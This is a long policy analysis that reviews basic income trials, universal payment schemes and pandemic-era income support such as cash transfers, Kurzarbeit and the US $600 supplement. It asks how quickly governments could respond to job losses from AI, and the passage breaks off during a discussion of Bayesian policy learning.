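Several Latin American governments adopted conditional cash transfers before they could see the full results of Mexico's Progresa trial. By contrast, researchers have run basic income trials for more than half a century, but hardly any country has adopted a national program.

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. Most trials have tested a narrower payment, often called a guaranteed income, that goes only to people who are poor or unemployed. The 19th (2024), a news site, counted more than 150 such programs in the United States since 2018, with over 50,000 recipients.

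The trials themselves have spread partly by imitation. Finland's researchers modeled their trial partly on the American trials of the 1970s, and the German team chose its participants so that it could compare its results with those of an American study.

### The main trials

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | First payments | Full results | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | Low-income two-parent families | Top-up to a guaranteed minimum | 3 years | 1968 | 1974 | 6 |
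| Seattle and Denver | Low-income families | Top-up to a guaranteed minimum | 3 or 5 years, longer for a few | 1970 | 1983 | 13 |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| Kenya (GiveDirectly) | About 23,000 adults | $0.75 a day, or about $500 at once | 12 years, 2 years or a single sum | 2018 | 2023, for the first two years only | 5 |
| Texas and Illinois (OpenResearch) | 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
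| Germany | 107 adults living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |

The first two were among four American trials of a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is low instead of taxing them. If G is the guaranteed minimum and t is the rate at which the payment shrinks as a family earns more, the family receives

payment = G − t × earnings

Suppose the guaranteed payment, G, is $1,000 a month and the reduction rate, t, is 50%, so each dollar a family earns lowers its payment by 50 cents. A family with no earnings receives $1,000. A family that earns $800 receives $600, for a total of $1,400. The payment falls to zero when earnings reach $2,000.

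The trials ended around 1980, though accounts differ by a few years on when the last one finished. Moffitt (1981) wrote in *The negative income tax* that the findings had come out in "uneven spurts". In one average across the four trials, included in a review by the philosopher Karl Widerquist, husbands worked 5% fewer hours than the comparison group, single mothers 13% fewer and wives 21% fewer. Few people stopped working altogether. Most of the reduction came from people who took longer to find a new job after losing or leaving one. Some of the trials also found better school attendance and fewer babies with low birth weight.

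Finland tested whether unemployed people would work more if they could keep their full benefit after finding a job. The basic income roughly equaled the after-tax benefit it replaced, so recipients who stayed unemployed had no more money than before, but they no longer had to look for work. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculate in *Removing Welfare Traps* that people taking a job at €2,000 a month would normally have lost 65.5% of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, compared with 42.5% for recipients.

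This large incentive had little effect. In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group's average of 49 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but new benefit rules that year affected the two groups differently, so the basic income may not explain the gain. In a survey, recipients also reported less depression and loneliness, according to *Basic income experiment* (2020), a summary by Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution that ran the trial. This evidence is weaker because fewer than a third of each group responded.

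The Kenyan trial comes closest to a real basic income, because every adult in the chosen villages received the money. The charity GiveDirectly promised 12 years of payments in 44 villages, 2 years in 80 others and a single large sum in another 71, while 100 villages received nothing. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found no change in total work after almost two years in the villages with 12-year payments. People did less paid farm work and more work in their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and depression fell. The single sum helped businesses about as much as the long-term payments but improved mental health less. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

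The OpenResearch trial found a clearer reduction in work. It gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The January 2026 version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the money reduced labor market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure and did not find better jobs. Their well-being improved in the first year but then returned to the control group's level.

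The German trial had almost the opposite results. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann et al., 2025) found no fall in employment and only a small, statistically insignificant shift toward part-time work. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler et al., 2025) found large improvements in mental health and life satisfaction that persisted 18 months after the payments ended.

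Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the money did more for the Germans because they lived alone and controlled all of it, while the American households had three members on average. The German payments were also larger relative to income, and Germany has nearly universal health insurance. The results on work may differ less than they seem, because the German study had only 107 recipients and could have missed a fall in employment as large as the American one.

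Even the quickest of these trials took more than three years from the first payment to full results, not counting planning. Finland's took five years from the government's announcement in May 2015. The government had wanted to include people with jobs, but the tax authority said it could not change its systems in time, and ministers did not want to wait. If AI eliminated a tenth of jobs within two years, a government that started a trial at the beginning would get the full results after those jobs were gone.

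### What a trial cannot show

A temporary payment may affect work differently from a permanent one. Few people would give up a career for three years of income, so a trial may underestimate how much people would eventually reduce their work under a permanent program. But some may take time off during the trial because the payments will end, which would make the trial overestimate the effect. Researchers estimated that participants in Seattle and Denver needed 2.4 years to adjust fully, which is most of a three-year trial.

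Trials also tend to recruit poor people, for whom the payment is large compared with what they can earn. One simulation that Widerquist cites used results from the trial in Gary, Indiana, to estimate that a national program would reduce work by 1.6%, compared with 4.5% among the participants.

A small trial has almost no effect on local prices and wages, while a national program might. The researchers in Kenya could look for such effects because they paid whole villages. Wages in farming and construction rose. The researchers detected no change in prices but could not rule out a meaningful one. However, donors funded the payments, whereas a national program would probably require higher taxes, which would affect how much people work and how they vote.

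For AI job loss, the most important limitation of these trials is that none took place in an economy permanently short of jobs. OpenResearch paid most of its money while wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly. If 100 people are competing for 60 jobs and a basic income leads 10 of them to stop looking, the other 90 can still fill all 60, so total employment need not fall. The usual worry that basic income discourages work would then matter less than it does at full employment.

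But the trials also provide little evidence on whether the payment alone would keep displaced workers out of poverty. In the OpenResearch trial, 58% of participants had a job at the start, and the payment added about 40% to the average household's income. A worker who has just lost a salary would have to replace it with the same $1,000. Finland's trial paid unemployed people, but they received no more than the control group while they were out of work.

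### What it would cost to pay everyone

The cost of a basic income depends on whether it includes all the money paid out or only the net amount moved from some people to others. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would have a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of national income.

To see the net cost, divide these adults into three groups of 90 million and assume that everyone in a group has the same income. A new 20% tax on all income would raise exactly enough to pay for the program.

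| Annual income | Basic income | New tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 |
| $45,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| $120,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

Most of the money goes back to the people who paid it. Only the top group loses money, about $1.1 trillion in total, or a third of the gross cost. A negative income tax with the same guarantee and tax rate would leave everyone in the same position but look much cheaper in the budget.

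Even so, the tax would take another 20 cents of every dollar anyone earned, and the calculation assumes that nobody would work less because of it. The payment of $12,000 a year would also be below the official poverty line for a single adult, about $16,000, so it would not be enough for a displaced worker who lived alone and had no other income.

If AI eliminated a tenth of jobs, 16.5 million people would lose their work, and paying only those people $12,000 a year would cost about $200 billion annually. A government that mainly wants to help displaced workers could pay each of them far more than $12,000 and still spend much less than a basic income would cost, provided it could identify them.

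### Nixon's plan and the programs Congress preferred

The United States came closest to a national guaranteed income under President Richard Nixon. In August 1969 he proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year, plus food stamps, to a family of four with no other income. The plan covered only families with children and required many of the adults to accept work or training, so it was not a basic income.

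The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. Conservatives in the Senate feared it would discourage work, while some liberals and welfare rights groups thought the payment was far too low and objected to the work requirement. The Senate Finance Committee rejected the plan that November. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but the Senate dropped the family payments in 1972.

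The trials were too slow to guide the decision on Nixon's income plan. The New Jersey trial had started only a year before he announced it. In February 1970 the administration released early findings from part of the sample, which showed no decline in work, but the full results came two years after the plan had failed.

Later results made another attempt less likely. In November 1978, years before the final report, a subcommittee under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had promoted the plan as Nixon's adviser, collected early findings from Seattle and Denver in the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials related to welfare research and experimentation* (1978). The findings seemed to show that the payments reduced work and led more couples to separate, and Moynihan said publicly that he had been wrong about a guaranteed income. Researchers never settled whether the effect on divorce was real,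 and a Canadian trial in Manitoba found a lower divorce rate among recipients. By the time of Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* (1986), the negative income tax had "fallen from favor".

The reduction in work probably worried politicians more than its cost justified. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that even the decline they found would reduce tax revenue only modestly. But many voters object to paying people who could work, whatever it costs, and Congress preferred programs that avoided this objection. In 1972 it created a guaranteed income for elderly, blind or disabled people, and in 1975 it introduced a tax credit for low-income working parents. After that, the people a guaranteed income would have helped most were the ones voters were least willing to support.

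Finland also adopted a competing policy at the start of 2018, halfway through the trial, when the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits. The researchers had recommended including more people that year, but the trial ended on schedule without expanding. According to *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*, on the Finnish government website Finland Toolbox, the model is unlikely to be used more widely in that form.

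### Payments that resemble a basic income

Alaska has made the longest-running payment of this kind. The state has put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund since the 1970s, and since 1982 it has paid nearly all residents, including children, an annual dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce total employment, though it increased part-time work. No other American state has followed in more than four decades. Mongolia paid its citizens from mining revenue only between 2010 and 2012.

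Iran started the largest program. In December 2010, less than a year after the law was approved, it sharply raised the prices of fuel and other subsidized goods and compensated almost the whole population with a monthly payment of about $45 per person. The payments added substantially to the incomes of poor families with several children, and later research found little sign that people worked less. But the government did not adjust the payment for inflation, so it lost most of its value within a decade. The government also removed many better-off families from the program. Other countries that cut fuel subsidies generally compensated only some of their people. Jordan, for example, set an income limit for compensation when it cut subsidies in 2012.

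Of these payments, only Ireland's grew out of a trial. In 2022 the government began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. In October 2025 it announced a permanent successor for 2026. The trial cost about €34 million a year, which a rich country can easily afford. It covered one occupation and turned away most people who qualified, so it is more a grant for artists than a basic income. No other country appears to have adopted a national version.

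The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, started a permanent, universal payment in November 2025. According to the Chilean news outlet El Ciudadano's *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality* (2026), each person receives about $800 a year in four installments from a $1 billion trust fund. The payment is too small to live on. People can choose a check, a bank transfer or a digital wallet, which matters on remote islands where checks take one to two weeks to arrive.

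At that rate the program costs about $32 million a year, or 3% of the fund. This looks sustainable, but only because the fund holds about $25,000 for every inhabitant. The United States would need a fund of about $8.5 trillion to do the same. The program is only a year old, and there is no sign yet that another country has copied it.

Taiwan has made universal payments without a permanent program. *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (Prochazka, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Basic Income Earth Network, reports that Taiwan paid residents NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025. The second payment was about a quarter of the median monthly wage. A bill for another NT$10,000 passed its first reading in May 2026 and was still in committee in July. More than a dozen local governments have announced their own payments, which suggests some imitation within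 Taiwan, though an approaching local election gave them another motive.

The Taiwanese opposition has also proposed a trigger that would make payments more automatic when tax revenue is at least 15% above target and the budget is in surplus. Revenue falls in an ordinary recession, so the trigger would fail when people most needed money. But AI could raise revenue while eliminating jobs, in which case the trigger might work. Taiwan's economy grew 8.68% in 2025, largely because of demand for AI chips, while many households saw little benefit.

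Alaska, the Marshall Islands and Taiwan paid people from money the government already had, and Iran used what it saved on subsidies. None of them had to persuade voters to accept a large new income tax. This may explain why decades of trials led to so few programs. The trials mainly tested how recipients behave, and even convincing results would not have given governments without a windfall the money to pay for a program. Officials may also have other reasons for ignoring evidence.

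### What AI has changed by late 2026

AI has brought basic income new supporters, including some who expect to profit from the technology, and the heads of the largest AI companies have supported versions of basic income for years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded the laboratory that ran the OpenResearch trial, and OpenAI paid $24 million of the nearly $40 million in transfers, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Google has helped fund pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026).

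In July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that governments could pay for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains taxes. He said this might be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, quotes his argument that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity." If he is right, AI could give many countries the kind of windfall that oil gave Alaska. But the companies that profit may be in only a few countries, and governments elsewhere might struggle to tax them.

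Even some supporters of basic income distrust these proposals. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance while a few owners keep most of the gains.

The change among governments is most visible in Germany, where conservative politicians have usually been cautious about basic income. *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in October that he wanted to keep examining the idea as a response to AI. On November 2, Chancellor Friedrich Merz hinted at sympathy for it at a government summit on digital policy, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). Both men belong to the center-right Christian Democrats, so their interest may make the idea more acceptable to voters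 who used to reject it. But neither man committed the government to an amount, a source of funding or a date.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Spanish region of Catalonia has taken a more concrete step. It approved five technical staff for its basic income office, for up to three years, to update and launch its plan for another pilot.

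## Income support during the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments began sending cash to hundreds of millions of people within weeks, without testing anything first, whereas more than fifty years of basic income trials have led to hardly any national programs. The pandemic response is the best available evidence that governments could keep up with fast job losses from AI.

A World Bank team tracked measures as governments announced them and counted 684 that 151 countries had planned, introduced or adapted by April 23, 2020 (Gentilini, Almenfi and colleagues, *Social Protection and Jobs Responses to COVID-19*, 2020). The last row of the table comes from a later review of the same data, Ugo Gentilini's *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (2022).

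| Date | Countries and territories | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2020 | 45 | 103 |
| April 23, 2020 | 151 | 684 |
| July 10, 2020 | 200 | 1,055 |
| End of 2021 | 223 | 3,856 |

A summary of the April edition describes a tenfold increase in measures since March 20, but the July edition gives 103 measures for that date, which makes the increase about 6.6-fold.

If the 223 countries and territories are the eventual adopters, the 10-to-90 time was roughly four months. For unemployment insurance it was 91 years.

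The comparison makes the pandemic response look better than it was, because Gentilini and colleagues counted almost any measure, including changes to old programs. In July, about a quarter of the social assistance measures only waived or postponed utility bills and similar payments. Others never got beyond an announcement. Of the 195 measures whose status the team could establish that month, 13% were still plans. Egypt had dropped a plan to pay 200,000 informal workers.

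Governments could act quickly partly because they had caused the loss of income. Officials who close restaurants know which workers will lose their pay and when, so they can recognize the problem almost immediately. The closures also removed the usual objection to paying people who could work, since the aim was to keep them at home. Gentilini counts about 204 million workers who received cash without conditions, 184 million of them in informal jobs. AI-driven layoffs, by contrast, would have no official starting date, and most governments would want displaced workers to look for new jobs.

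### From announcement to payment

Cash transfers reached 1.36 billion people in 2020 and 2021, or about one in six worldwide. Extending a program to new people took an average of 26 days from announcement to first payment, ranging from 2 to 119 days. Raising benefits for existing recipients took 18 days on average and 67 at most.

These averages cover only 98 of more than a thousand cash transfer measures, and the governments that recorded the dates may have been better organized than the rest. They also measure the wait for the first payment, and many people waited much longer. Japan promised money to all of its roughly 125 million people. Some were paid in May 2020, most in late June or early July, and a few in August. Local offices had to answer many inquiries and check mailed envelopes. Online applications took even longer than postal ones because the municipalities had not prepared for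 them.

The payments also ended quickly. The average program lasted 4.5 months, and nearly half of the new ones paid only once. By July 2020 the World Bank team had found six programs that paid everyone, the closest thing to a basic income, and five of them paid only once. Governments extended about 16% of measures, by an average of 6.3 months. A program of average length with an average extension covered only about 11 of the 24 months to the end of 2021. Recipients often learned of an extension at the last minute. Jersey extended its payments on the day they were due to end, and the Maldives let its program lapse in June and restarted it in October.

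If an office worker whose occupation has disappeared needs two years to retrain and find a job, a program of average length would support them for only a few months, less than a fifth of that time.

The payments were about 70% higher than transfers before the pandemic but averaged only 46% of median income. In ten Latin American countries, social assistance replaced nearly 80% of normal earnings for recipients in the poorest fifth of households, about 30% in the next fifth and 20% in the middle fifth. Many of the office workers whom AI might displace earn more than people in the middle fifth, so similar payments would replace an even smaller share of their income.

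### How much existing registers helped

Many governments keep a social registry, a database of households' incomes and living conditions that officials use to decide who qualifies for help. Among the 47 programs in Gentilini's figures, those that found recipients through a registry paid fastest.

| How officials found recipients | Programs | Average days to first payment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
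| Social registry | 5 | 11 | 3–15 |
| Other databases | 24 | 25 | 3–102 |
| Other databases and new enrollment | 4 | 19 | 3–35 |
| New enrollment only | 14 | 36 | 2–87 |

Only five programs in the sample relied on a registry, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But individual countries had similar experiences. Peru paid households in its registry in May 2020, while those that had to register first waited until August. Morocco paid members of its health insurance program for the poor within three days of the launch, because it already had their details.

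A registry was not enough, however. In low- and middle-income countries, registries covered only about 21% of the population before the pandemic, mostly the poorest. The closures cut the incomes of taxi drivers, waiters and shopkeepers who had earned too much to be listed. Pakistan and the Philippines had large registries and paid a large share of their people, but some of the data were out of date and officials had to supplement them.

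A registry was not always necessary. Togo used its voter roll instead and built a payment platform during the pandemic. Officials in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo, used satellite images to choose poor, flood-prone districts and got anonymized lists of phone subscribers there from the mobile networks. They excluded people with smartphones or high phone spending and invited the rest to register by text message. The program paid 100,000 people $25 a month for six months. Across 48 countries, Gentilini finds only a moderate correlation between the share of people in a registry and the share who received cash.

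Some of these shortcuts would not work for AI job loss. Guatemala chose most recipients by their low electricity use, which is a reasonable sign of long-term poverty. But an accountant who lost a job last month probably uses as much electricity as before. Tax and payroll records would identify such a person better. About 27% of the pandemic programs in low- and middle-income countries used tax or social security data. These records cover office workers well in rich countries, but they do little to identify graduates who have never had a job.

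### Rich and poor countries

High-income countries spent about $715 per person on social protection and labor programs in 2020 and 2021, roughly 93 times the $7.70 spent in low-income countries. The United States accounted for 64% of the world total of just over $3 trillion. Gentilini could find spending data for only 23% of programs, but fuller data would be very unlikely to close the gap between rich and poor countries.

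Much of the gap reflects how much richer some countries are. Spending averaged about 2% of national income worldwide, ranging from 1.1% in the Middle East and North Africa to 7.4% in North America. In low-income countries, the average transfer was worth nearly 80% of median income, a higher share than in rich countries, but transfers reached few people. Among low-income countries, only Gambia and Sudan reported paying more than a fifth of their population.

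Gentilini and colleagues found almost no relationship between how strict a country's lockdown was and how many people received cash. Peru and Bolivia combined strict rules with large cash programs, while Honduras had similar rules and paid far fewer people. The severity of the shock seems to have mattered less than money, administration and political choice.

Governments borrowed heavily to pay for this support. Gross debt rose worldwide by about 13% of national income between 2019 and 2021, although that also reflects other spending and lost revenue. A government can justify borrowing for an emergency that it expects to end, but it would need a lasting source of money to support people after permanent job losses. A poor country that lost its call centers to AI might have neither the savings nor the tax base to support the workers.

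### Job retention schemes

Richer countries also supported workers through job retention schemes, which are public subsidies that keep people on the payroll while their hours are cut or suspended. The best known is Germany's Kurzarbeit ("short-time work").

A German firm with too little work can reduce hours instead of dismissing people. It pays employees normally for the hours they work, plus 60% of the take-home pay they lose (67% if they have children), and the public employment service refunds the payment for lost hours. If a firm halves the hours of a worker without children who takes home €2,000 a month, the worker loses €1,000 and gets €600 of it back, for a total of €1,600. If there is no work at all, the worker receives €1,200. When orders return, the firm restores the hours and does not have to recruit or train anyone.

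The scheme became famous after the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. *Job retention schemes during the COVID‑19 lockdown and beyond*, an OECD study, reports that it covered 4% of German employees at its peak in that crisis and 19% in May 2020. Manufacturing accounted for 80% of its use in the financial crisis, because export orders had collapsed and firms wanted to keep skilled workers. A similar scheme in France covered 1% of employees in the financial crisis and 33% in May 2020.

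Germany made its short-time work scheme easier to use in March 2020. A firm could apply once 10% of its workforce had reduced hours, down from 30%, and the state refunded all social insurance contributions for the lost hours, compared with half in the financial crisis. In April the government raised the payment to 70% of lost earnings from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh.

Twenty-three OECD countries already had a short-time work scheme when the pandemic began, and eight introduced one in response. Other countries, including Australia and New Zealand, paid wage subsidies to firms that had lost revenue. Britain announced its furlough scheme on March 20, 2020, and opened it to claims a month later. Almost all the new short-time schemes paid only for workers whose hours had fallen to zero. This restriction made them simpler to set up and harder to abuse, but firms could not use them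 to share the remaining work among more people.

According to the OECD, job retention schemes supported about 50 million jobs in May 2020, about ten times as many as during the financial crisis. A later OECD study, *Job retention schemes during the COVID‑19 crisis* (2021), reports a peak of about 60 million jobs, or 20% of employment, in April 2020.

The schemes saved far fewer jobs than they supported, since some firms would have kept their workers anyway. The OECD estimated that the schemes saved up to 21 million jobs, about a third of those supported, according to The National's *OECD Covid jobs crisis is far from over and vaccinations are key* (2021). The 2021 study estimates that the number of employees might have fallen by 11% in the second quarter of 2020, instead of 4%, if every cut in hours had become a cut in jobs. It treats this as an upper limit, because firms also had access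 to emergency loans and other help.

Few firms in the United States used short-time work programs in 2020, even though 26 states, with about 70% of the population, had them and the federal government paid their full cost. The OECD attributes the low take-up to administrative bottlenecks, employers who had never heard of the programs, limits on how far employers could cut hours, and the social security contributions they still owed for hours not worked.

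### Why the schemes suit closures better than automation

Job retention schemes work best when the job will come back. A restaurant that reopens after three months needs cooks and waiters, and its old staff already know the work. As restrictions eased, the share of OECD workers in the schemes fell from 20% to 7% by September 2020. By the end of 2021 it was 1.3% (Scarpetta, Carcillo and Hijzen, 2022, *Riding the waves*).

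If software has taken over the work, it may never return. Suppose keeping an idle worker on the payroll costs the state €1,200 a month, while a dismissal and a later new hire would cost the firm and the worker a combined €10,000. If the work returns after six months, the state has spent €7,200 to avoid a €10,000 loss. If it never returns, the state has spent €28,800 after two years and only postponed the dismissal. Unemployment benefits could also have given the worker an income during that time, without tying them to a firm that no longer needed them.

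The OECD similarly warns about firms in long-term decline. As healthy firms stop using a scheme, those that remain are increasingly firms with permanent problems, and their workers may miss openings elsewhere. The OECD found little sign of this in the first months of the pandemic, but there were few vacancies then.

Many firms that replaced workers with AI would not qualify for the pandemic wage subsidies, because these generally required a fall in revenue and a firm that automates successfully may sell more than before. Subsidies for existing jobs also cannot help young people whom firms never hire, the group with the clearest losses in the American payroll data.

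The schemes could still give workers time to prepare. The OECD recommends offering training during reduced hours and letting workers register with the employment service before they lose their jobs. Germany also pays a separate allowance for up to 12 months to people whose jobs are disappearing permanently. They move to a transfer company that helps them train and look for work. This is closer than ordinary Kurzarbeit to what workers displaced by AI might need, although a year may be too short to learn a new occupation.

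### The $600 supplement in the United States

The United States relied mainly on unemployment benefits. The CARES Act, a relief law signed on March 27, 2020, added $600 a week to each recipient's benefit for about four months. It also let people collect benefits for more weeks and created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed, gig workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out. Congress temporarily covered these workers within weeks of the first closures, whereas it had taken four decades to bring farm and domestic workers into the ordinary system.

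Some legislators had wanted to replace each worker's full wage. But states run unemployment insurance, many on decades-old computer systems, and the Labor Department warned that they could not quickly reprogram those systems to calculate a different supplement for each worker. A flat $600 a week was easier, and it filled the gap for a typical worker between the average benefit of around $370 a week and average earnings of about $970.

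It overcompensated people with low wages and undercompensated those with high wages. The percentages in the next table are shares of earlier pay and assume a state that replaces half of that pay, up to $500 a week.

| Earlier weekly pay | State benefit alone | With $600 | With $300, the later supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 (50%) | $850 (170%) | $550 (110%) |
| $1,000 | $500 (50%) | $1,100 (110%) | $800 (80%) |
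| $1,500 | $500 (33%) | $1,100 (73%) | $800 (53%) |

The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible unemployed workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. This did little harm during a lockdown, but it gave opponents a strong argument against renewing the supplement. The supplement used a crude formula so that it could be paid quickly, but better computers would have made that formula unnecessary.

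Even the simple version overwhelmed the states. About 6 million people filed new unemployment claims in a single week at the end of March, compared with the previous record of about 700,000, set in 1982. Florida's website failed so often that the state handed out paper forms, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The new program for the self-employed took even longer, because states had no wage records for them and had to set up a separate application. Many people waited weeks for their first payment, and some waited months.

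Another part of the same law delivered money much faster. The federal tax agency began depositing one-time payments of up to $1,200 per adult in mid-April, less than three weeks after the signing. It already had the incomes and bank details of tens of millions of taxpayers, and it did not need to know who had lost a job. Identifying the unemployed was slow, and it would also be slow for any benefit reserved for workers displaced by AI.

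Speed also made fraud easier. At first, applicants to the program for self-employed workers only had to state that they qualified, and criminals used stolen identities to collect benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that the unemployment programs lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud. States responded with identity checks, which delayed legitimate claims.

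The supplement ended in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%. Trump used disaster funds to pay a smaller one for up to six weeks. Congress could not agree on a replacement until December, and a new $300 weekly supplement became law on December 27. The same law extended the program for the self-employed, which Gentilini notes was due to expire four days later.

A March 2021 law extended the benefits until early September. About half the states withdrew from some or all of the federal programs that summer, mostly arguing that the benefits discouraged people from working. When the programs ended everywhere on September 6, more than seven million people lost all their benefits. The unemployment rate was only around 5% by then, but the law had set the end date in advance, with no trigger to extend payments if the rate stayed high.

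### Whether governments copied one another

Most research on policy diffusion during the pandemic concerns restrictions rather than income support. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement and information campaigns in 36 OECD countries. Nearly 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, although the virus had spread much further in some than in others.

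The study counted how many countries in the same region had already adopted each measure. Each additional adopter raised a country's daily rate of adoption by about 32%, with a plausible range of 13% to 54%. Three more adopters would more than double the rate (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly, and the main results were the same when the researchers used confirmed cases instead. More democratic countries acted later but were more sensitive to what their neighbors did.

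This is good evidence of influence, but neighboring governments may also have feared the same approaching outbreak, which their own death counts did not yet reflect. They also heard the same advice. *Diffusion by Leadership* (Shen and Vega, 2025) finds that the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on March 11 sped up adoption of the measures the organization recommended. Within five days, 31 countries closed their schools. The declaration did not speed up travel restrictions, which governments adopted against the organization's advice. Shen and Vega conclude that governments followed both the organization and one another.

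The copying involved little learning. *Contagious COVID-19 Policies* finds that governments followed countries that were nearby, politically similar or shared their language. Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig studied OECD countries until March 2022, and ECAEF's *Policy emulation and government intervention* describes restrictions spreading from the nearest countries rather than from those that had contained the virus best. Governments copied decisions to tighten restrictions much more than decisions to loosen them, as PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings* also reports. The evidence they could learn from grew from almost none in March 2020 to a great deal by 2022.

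None of these studies tested whether income support spread in the same way. It may have spread indirectly. If a government closed its shops because its neighbors had, it then had thousands of shop workers to support, whether or not it knew how the neighbors were supporting theirs. Governments announced more measures in March 2020 than in any other month, which fits this explanation but fits equally well with governments responding separately to a common shock.

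Governments seem to have followed domestic habits when choosing measures. Social assistance made up 84% of the measures in sub-Saharan Africa, where few people have social insurance, but less than half in Europe and Central Asia, where governments could expand social insurance and wage subsidies. Most OECD countries that used short-time work already had a scheme. The eight that introduced one may have learned from Germany's experience in the financial crisis, which would mean they adopted a tested policy in time. However, the OECD's studies don't record where these countries got the idea.

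The four-month spread therefore mainly reflects how fast governments act in a shared emergency. AI job losses would produce a similar response only if governments saw them as a shared emergency too.

### What lasted

By February 2022, only about a fifth of the measures with available data were still running. One was South Africa's monthly grant of 350 rand, then about $20, for people with little or no income. The government raised it to 370 rand in 2024. The grant has strengthened an older South African campaign for a permanent basic income, but it is far too small to live on. In the United States, Congress let a temporary monthly payment to most families with children expire at the end of 2021.

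Some countries kept parts of their delivery systems after the payments stopped. Togo, which had little social protection before 2020, began building a permanent system. Ghana, Indonesia, Mali, Mauritania and Nigeria added information they collected during the pandemic to their social registries. This could shorten the delay in a future crisis if officials keep the records up to date. But Gentilini finds that most administrative procedures went back to what they had been.

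Public support for wider benefits also faded. *Welfare state support during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ebbinghaus, Lehner and Naumann, 2022) compared three German survey rounds from before March 2020 with three afterwards. Support for measures such as unemployment insurance and family benefits rose at first but returned to its earlier level within a year. Ebbinghaus and colleagues suggest that early in the pandemic almost anyone could imagine losing a job or falling seriously ill, and that the majority paid more attention to the cost once it became clear who was really at risk.

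British opinion moved even less. YouGov's *Did COVID-19 transform our attitudes to welfare* reports that hostility to welfare fell during the first wave but rebounded that summer. By May 2021, the share of people who thought the unemployed got too much support was six percentage points lower than before the pandemic, while views on the conditions attached to benefits had not changed.

If the German explanation is right, AI could build lasting support for displaced workers only if most voters kept feeling that their own jobs were at risk. Job losses confined to a few occupations might produce little sympathy, or sympathy that faded before parliament acted. Protecting people from layoffs may not build support for the unemployed either. Zola (2024), in *COVID‐19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State*, found that German workers who lost their jobs became more supportive of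 a decent standard of living for the unemployed than other workers did. Workers on job retention schemes changed their views no more than people who had worked throughout.

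## Whether governments copy what has been shown to work

During the pandemic, governments copied their neighbors' restrictions with little regard for how well those restrictions had worked. If they responded to AI job loss the same way, a poor policy could spread as quickly as a good one. To avoid that, officials would have to find out what had protected workers elsewhere and act on it.

The dates when governments adopt a policy do not show whether officials are copying what has been shown to work. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* points out that governments run by the same party, for example, may act alike because their voters make similar demands. Researchers can test for copying better by checking whether governments follow successes more often than failures, or by giving research findings to a random group of officials and comparing their decisions with those of officials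 who did not receive them.

### How an ideal learner would use foreign results

Researchers often compare officials with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, use this version:

new estimate = (1 − π) × old estimate + π × reported result

π = P / (P + V)

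Here π is the weight on the new evidence. P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the old estimate, so it is large when the government is unsure. V is the variance of the reported result, which is large when the study was small or the program might work differently at home. If n countries report independently, their average replaces the single result, and V / n replaces V.

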